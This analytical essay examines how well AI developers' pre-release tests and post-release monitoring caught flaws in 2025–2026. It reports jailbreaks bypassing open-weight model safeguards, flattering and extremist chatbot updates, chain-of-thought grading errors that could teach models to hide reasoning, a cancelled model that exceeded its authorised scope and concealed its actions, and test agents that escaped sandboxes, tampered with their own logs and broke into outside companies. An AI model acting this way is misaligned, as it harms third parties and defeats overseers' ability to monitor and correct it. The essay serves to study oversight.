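The model's safeguards were weak even when unaltered. On 9 November, five days after the weights came out, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

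Results for Z.AI's models came later still. In August 2026 the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned two weeks of testing and stronger controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, three days early.

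A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but others also found the model highly capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the strongest result the firm had seen from an openly available model.

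| Model | Weights | Outside tester | Result | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | −4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | Struppek and colleagues | 9 November | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI | 8 July | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August | CAISI | 17 September | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August | Fasano and colleagues | 29 September | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August | Irregular | 29 October | 65 |

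Most of these are publication dates, and the developers may have heard some of the findings sooner. Not all of the testers meant to inform the release. Still, a developer that wanted to use this evidence before publishing GLM-5.3 would have had to wait until at least mid-September.

### The case for publishing anyway

Some of that evidence might not exist without publication. Irregular ran its own copy of the model for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it avoided the shared connections and developer's limits that testers of closed models often face. Researchers can also retrain an open model to see how its safeguards hold up. This access is an advantage, but it helps only later decisions, because the release that made the research possible has already happened.

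Defenders also benefit. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Z.AI claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Moonshot makes a similar argument for teams that maintain old software, which seldom gets a security review.

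The developers' main argument is that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. This reasoning supported the release of gpt-oss, and K3.1 Pro also scored below an open rival on Moonshot's test. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one mostly deprives legitimate users of it, and little is gained by waiting for another test before deciding.

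The public record so far also gives some support to people who think the danger is exaggerated. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence of safety, though, because the developer has no records of what a model does on an attacker's own computers, and investigators may take months to work out which tools an attacker used.

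The argument that similar models already exist fails when those models are closed. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blanco. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, whose access it could end, whereas publishing GLM-5.3 gave a comparable ability to everyone else.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Moonshot's open models went from solving a third of the hacking tasks to four fifths in a little over three months. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open rival, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

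Moonshot uses a different limit. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. This limit delays dangerous abilities in open models but does not cap them. If closed models became able to break into most hospitals' computers, the limit would allow an open model to do the same three months later, even if the hospitals had not fixed their systems. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so defenders who depend on that gap are getting less time to prepare.

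## Flaws found after a model was released

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can still fix a flaw found after release. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how such flaws got past the checks. In three of them, somebody stopped the model within days. For comparison, OpenAI's tests of another model finished in time, and the company cancelled it before release in September 2026 because of the results.

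### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This kind of training scores the model's answers and makes it more likely to write the sort that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

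Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions and its safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The model did well on the test questions, and the users liked it. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the experts' unease.

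The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The detection lag was therefore about three days and the response lag about two.

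ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollback restored the earlier model, but it could not reverse any decisions users had made on the faulty model's advice.

Another week of the same tests would probably not have caught the flaw, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. A test that scored answers for sycophancy might have caught it in the time available, and OpenAI said it was adding one to its launch process. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

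OpenAI could also have delayed the update without adding any tests. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, and users already had a working model, so users would have lost little by waiting another week while the company found out what was bothering its experts.

### Grok's extremist posts

Users of the social network X can tag xAI's chatbot Grok in a post to get a public reply. On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company changed some of the software that passes instructions to the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the change brought old instructions back into use. One told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

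For hours on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. xAI said its staff noticed the responses that morning and began investigating at once. It disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, 16 hours after the change. X users may have noticed the responses before xAI's staff did. A post from Grok's account that day thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI to find problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

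In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said the company conducts extensive evaluations before any update. Lim also wrote that the underlying model had not changed, which may explain why those evaluations did not help. A test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after the software change. Users interacted with the model and its instructions together, and xAI apparently did not test that combination after the change, or did not test it well enough.

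xAI's explanation has a rival. PolitiFact cites a report by The Verge that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the holiday weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI made those changes deliberately, and the extremist posts followed. Outsiders can't rerun the bot with one set of changes and without the other, so they have only the company's word that the old instructions were to blame.

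Under either explanation, a short test would probably have revealed the problem. xAI identified the responsible lines by running experiments on the instructions, and Grok was posting extreme replies in public throughout the day. Generating a few hundred trial replies to hostile posts might have exposed the flaw within an hour.

xAI deleted the old instructions and added tests to its release process, but it could not delete the episode from the internet. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation of a new fault in Grok 4, the model that replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". Senator Hickenlooper's office noted that xAI had launched Grok 4 without any documentation of its safety testing.

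### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day, it also gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so the public release depended on the safeguards.

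Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that UK AISI had made progress towards one in early testing. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

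By Friday 12 June, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Press reports tied the order to the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script was messaging Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

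The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials might reasonably have seen a bypass so soon after launch as a sign that more serious ones would follow. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the matter as a safety issue that Anthropic should fix, and said the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

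Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

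The comparison is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, since anyone could have obtained it elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic also stood to benefit from a favorable answer, and the government did not publish its own analysis.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, more than 18 days after the shutdown. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic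 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the shutdown harder to explain.

More testing before launch might have found this jailbreak, but probably not all the others like it. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour looking for a jailbreak, that would total 2,000 hours, which is comparable to all the testing before launch. No developer can expect its testers to keep finding jailbreaks before users do.

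The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The wait-or-release calculation assumed that tests raise no false alarms, but on Anthropic's account this finding was close to a false alarm. Users lost the model for more than two weeks, and the gain in safety was small.

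### A training error in several OpenAI models

Many AI models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it, often with automatic monitors, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still act on them, which would make these checks unreliable. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders, the language models that score another model's work during training.

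In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen models' reasoning during part of the training of several models it had already released. OpenAI had built a system that detects this kind of exposure automatically, and found the error by scanning its past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

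OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't. OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning to tell what it is doing also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

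Redwood Research mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It remained concerned about a possibility that both measurements would miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning. Redwood tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the error had suppressed this or other worrying statements.

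OpenAI revised its post to answer Redwood's most important questions, but some of its reassurances still depend on evidence it did not share. Redwood noted that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good.

Checking the training process is a better way to find this error than testing the finished models for longer, because a model that has learned to leave worrying statements out of its reasoning would look safer to testers than one that hasn't. Developers can also check the process during training, long before launch. OpenAI's detection system arrived too late for these models, but it may prevent the same error in later ones.

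OpenAI couldn't respond with a simple rollback either, because it sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. A later model may already have learned to leave things out of its reasoning. Redwood thinks this and other ways reasoning can become misleading may matter more than the small amount of training the error affected.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos. It went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the problem, which shows that even specialists following the subject closely could not see OpenAI's error from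 outside.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before release

OpenAI's tests had already slowed the release of one model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, its highest risk level. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after concluding that it did reach the critical level and strengthening the protections against misuse, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

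OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the launch after internal tests. The model was meant to be much better at working without human help, but in the tests it used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

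The report came out by 29 September. The result and the decision therefore came at least two days before a launch would have committed OpenAI, even if it had planned to launch on 1 October, and more than four weeks before if it had planned to launch at the end of the month.

The check worked partly because of its timing, but also because the tests measured the behaviour that turned out to be the problem, OpenAI could compare the results with the previous model's, and the company cancelled the launch because of them. In April 2025, its tests for deception could seldom block a launch, and OpenAI promised to change this after the GPT-4o episode. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have launched the model if it hadn't made the promise.

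OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Users therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new models as better and more efficient than earlier ones, so the delay may have harmed OpenAI and its customers fairly little.

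No one knows how much harm the cancellation prevented. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, also welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

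The tests also finished before the public release but not before OpenAI's staff ran the model, since they had to run it to learn that it exceeded its instructions. A model with that fault can do damage during a test, as other OpenAI agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Four causes

A check can fail because testers had too little time or ran the wrong test, because managers overruled a warning, or because the flaw shows up only when very large numbers of people use the model. Some cases fit these causes better than others.

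| Case | Main cause | Would the same tests have caught it with more time? | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Wrong test, and a warning overruled | Probably not | A test for sycophancy, or a pause to look into the experts' unease |
| Grok | Wrong test | No, if they covered only the model | A short trial of the complete bot after the change |
| Fable 5 | Too few people looking, compared with the number after launch | Possibly this jailbreak, but not every similar one | A longer search before launch |
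| OpenAI training error | Wrong test | Probably not | An automatic check during training |

Lack of time is the main complaint of outside testers, but it doesn't clearly explain any of these failures. In the GPT-4o and Grok cases, a suitable test could have taken only hours or days. The testers may still be right, because the flaws that become public are mostly ones that ordinary users can see, such as a chatbot praising Hitler. If a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen because nobody had time to test for it properly, the novice won't report it, and the case may never become public.

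None of the four is a clear example of a flaw that only mass use would reveal, either. Users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within three days, but a few experts had already sensed something wrong. That cause applies better to very rare failures and to effects that build up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for advice. OpenAI expects its evaluations to keep missing some subtle changes in behaviour that real use will expose. For such changes, a longer test adds little unless it involves many more people, and the developer has to rely on noticing problems quickly and being able to withdraw the model.

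The overruled warning at OpenAI raises a different problem, because more testing would have given managers additional favourable results to set against their experts' judgement. OpenAI needed a rule for what to do when careful testers are uneasy but can't say exactly why, and its promise to block launches on "qualitative signals" is an attempt at one.

### How often this happens

These cases don't show how often releases have serious flaws that a check could have caught in time. Calculating that rate would require a list of all releases, including minor updates, and knowing which of them had such flaws. Companies don't publish that list, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered.

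GPT-4o's updates are the closest available example of a series in which failures can be counted. If the April 2025 update was one of the five major updates that OpenAI mentions, and the other four had no comparable flaw, one in five went badly wrong. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would then run from about 0.5% to 72%. Even this wide interval makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, since the series attracts attention only because of its one known failure. Someone who picked five updates at random from all developers might find no such failures.

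Databases of incidents don't solve the problem, because they depend on press coverage. The OECD's monitor, for example, collects AI incidents and hazards from press articles. Its entry on GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), records a danger that OpenAI found before release, so the monitor's total mixes successful checks with failed ones. The entry's AI-generated summary also states that OpenAI had paused development of the model, although Axios had reported a pause only in internal activities that didn't meet the new security requirements. A rise in entries could mean more flaws, better testing or more reporters writing about AI.

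Checks that finish in time are probably even harder to count, because a company that fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to tell anyone, and customers see only a model that works. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported the cancellation and an OpenAI executive discussed it.

Hindsight also distorts how we judge warnings. After the GPT-4o rollback, it is hard to tell how much weight OpenAI should have given the expert testers' remark that the model felt slightly off, because testers may have said the same about other updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, blocking a launch whenever they are uneasy would hold up half of all launches. If they object to one in 20, it would hold up few launches and might have prevented this failure. OpenAI could work out how often testers object from its launch records, but outsiders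 can't.

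## How long harmful incidents went unnoticed

By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI prevented only the harm that would have begun at launch. METR had argued in January 2025 that a model can endanger the public before it is released. Testing before release suits cars and toys, which mostly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can also harm non-users while it is still inside the company that built it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that nobody gave it, possibly even during training.

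METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities earlier, before wide internal use at the latest, and to monitor what their models do inside the company. Eighteen months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI never meant to release it, so a check timed to its launch would never have happened.

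The incident also complicates METR's advice, because the models caused the harm during a test for a dangerous ability. Earlier testing would only have created the danger sooner. A waiting period before internal use has the same weakness if the company uses it to run tests in an environment that the model can escape.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little human help. OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet.

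OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that agents in its research systems had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw agents leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

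The agents' activity disabled a shared internal system late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and brought up a replacement. The tests resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They began obtaining Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July and kept expanding their access until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

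On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time about unusual activity in its own systems, and began stopping the tests. It found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed | Timing relative to the breach of 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued | 46 days before |
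| 27 June | Suspicious activity linked to the hacking test | On-call staff advised against stopping the test | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Agents in control of a shared internal system | Repairs, then a restart on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests the same day | 8 days after |

All three alerts came on a weekend, and the one on 19 July arrived at about 5 a.m. in California. A small on-call team may be slower to recognise something new than a full weekday team, though OpenAI does not blame staffing for its decisions. The intrusion at Hugging Face also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

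OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because staff running hacking tests expect to see suspicious activity. That excuse is weaker for the alert of 5 July, because by then responders had evidence that somebody controlled a system that the agents were only supposed to use.

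Outsiders have examined only part of this history. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. They found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The period they reviewed began ten days after the June decision and ended six days before the July alert, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

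### Eight days to notice, or 22 to act

Agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 p.m. on 19 July. By that measure, the detection lag was a little over eight days. Responders began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. that day, so the response lag was about five and a half hours.

OpenAI noticed a problem earlier, and acted on it more slowly, than these figures suggest. It saw agents misbehaving in the same test on 27 June, two weeks before they harmed Hugging Face, and took 22 days from that alert to stop the tests for good. Better monitoring would shorten the eight days, but to act sooner on the June alert, OpenAI needed a rule about what staff must do when they see something they don't understand.

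Hugging Face, whose own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, was faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last hostile action at 2:14 p.m. on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access and less than two and a half days after the first data leak. OpenAI's response did not shorten the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended almost six days earlier.

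The five and a half hours did matter inside OpenAI. At 2:43 p.m. on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's storage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

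OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but it later found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. A company may need an up-to-date list of everywhere a model is running to switch it off quickly.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. When a monitor flags something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

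According to OpenAI, people still have to decide to pause, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered.

The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. If OpenAI had used both half-hours in full, staff would have paused the tests at about 1:03 p.m., an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have made more difference on 27 June. Responders investigated that alert and found a real cause, so they could hardly have called it false. The new rule would have required them to justify continuing the test, rather than stopping it as under the old practice.

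OpenAI also says its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents had been on the internet for three days by then. But OpenAI had already studied this attack when it made that judgement, and a new kind of attack might look different. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents had put considerable effort into tampering with records of their own actions. A monitor that relies on such records could alert staff late or not at all.

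The 30 minutes also start only when a monitor flags the activity. If that takes eight days, staff can follow the rule and still pause the test eight days and one hour after the harm began.

Anthropic has built a tool that scans a model's actions as the model works. When an action looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, the tool automatically blocks it, ends the task and then alerts a person. This makes the response almost immediate for attempts the tool detects, though it will also end some harmless tasks.

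### Three months unnoticed at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

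The tests used environments run by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the environments were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it identified the company as real and continued.

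Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything and, unlike Hugging Face, might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

In one of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The site's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. The removal limited how many systems were exposed well before Anthropic knew about the incident, and possibly months before any person did. But Anthropic still had to find the incident before it could tell a company whose credentials the model had taken.

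Other testers found similar cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI is adding monitoring that should block a misbehaving agent in real time. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved much like those at other companies, and promised a full account after investigating.

Google was the last to disclose. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Irregular said that by late July it had notified the affected AI companies. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

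| Developer | Earliest known harm | Developer knew of it | Public disclosure | Time to find out | Time from then to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 30 July | About 12–16 weeks | 6 days |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | About 7–13 weeks | 7–8 weeks |

OpenAI had the most serious incident but found out soonest, partly because its agents caused enough disturbance to set off alarms at two companies. The quieter break-ins at Anthropic and Google went unnoticed until someone searched old records.

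Irregular confirmed that the same security issues were behind the Gemini case and similar ones at other companies, so the incidents are not independent evidence of how often models misbehave. They do show that three large developers could each use a faulty test environment for weeks without realising it.

Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of what staff will face under a 30-minute rule. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a monitor caught all six but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, it would raise about 147 alerts, of which 141 would be false. Checking each false alert for half an hour would take about 70 hours, which a large company can easily spare. The greater danger is that staff who see about 24 false alerts for every real one will dismiss the real one too.

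### Products with users, and without

Users of a public product can notice its faults. They helped expose GPT-4o's flattery within about three days and Grok's extremist posts within hours. The companies whose systems the test agents entered were not users of those agents and had no reason to watch for them.

How much harm occurs before anyone notices depends on how likely each victim is to report it. Suppose each harmful event has a probability *q* of leading to a report, independently of the others. On average, the first report comes with event number

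1 ÷ *q*

If one victim in ten reports the harm, the first report comes after about ten harmful events. If one in 1,000 does, it comes after about 1,000. The number of users affects how soon the first report comes, but not the average number of harmful events before it. At a reporting rate of one in 1,000, a chatbot that harms 100 people a day would go unreported for ten days on average, and one that harms one person a day for almost three years.

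A developer can raise *q* by looking for harms that nobody reports. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method OpenAI has studied. A reasoning model reads real conversations and uses people's responses to find and diagnose mistakes. The method should work best when a mistake annoys or surprises someone. It might do worse with flattery, which GPT-4o's users liked, and it can't help in an automated test where no person takes part.

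Internal use can expose some failures before they reach the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the findings to build new tests. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

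Some harms can't be noticed quickly, however hard a company looks. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that the correct answers needed to judge a system may arrive late or never. If a court uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, nobody can fully check the prediction until that time has passed. By then the court may have used the software in thousands of other cases.

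People may also disagree about whether there is a harm to detect. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The tool's developer answered that the scores were fair by another standard, under which a given score must mean the same risk for each group. Without an agreed standard, there is no agreed date for when the harm began or when somebody detected it.

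Responses can also be slow for technical reasons. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company correcting a deployed system has too little time to retrain it fully and needs faster ways to turn audit findings into changes. OpenAI made a quick fix of this kind when it changed GPT-4o's instructions overnight.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous statistical monitoring of deployed systems, with an estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. They argue for measuring such failures but don't survey how long companies take to find them. The typical detection lag for deployed AI is therefore still unknown, and it is hard to determine from incident databases.

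### What incident databases leave out

To calculate both lags from a database, a researcher needs to know when the harm began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped. Because the OECD's monitor relies on press articles, an entry's date can be far from all three. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers break-ins between April and July. Using the entry's date for the incident would place the earliest harm at least four months too late.

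The monitor can also count one event twice. It has two entries for Meta's incident, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes a model that exploited a weakness in another company's systems and mentions modifications to them. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. An AI system wrote both summaries. A researcher could combine duplicates by hand, but would still have to decide which description to believe.

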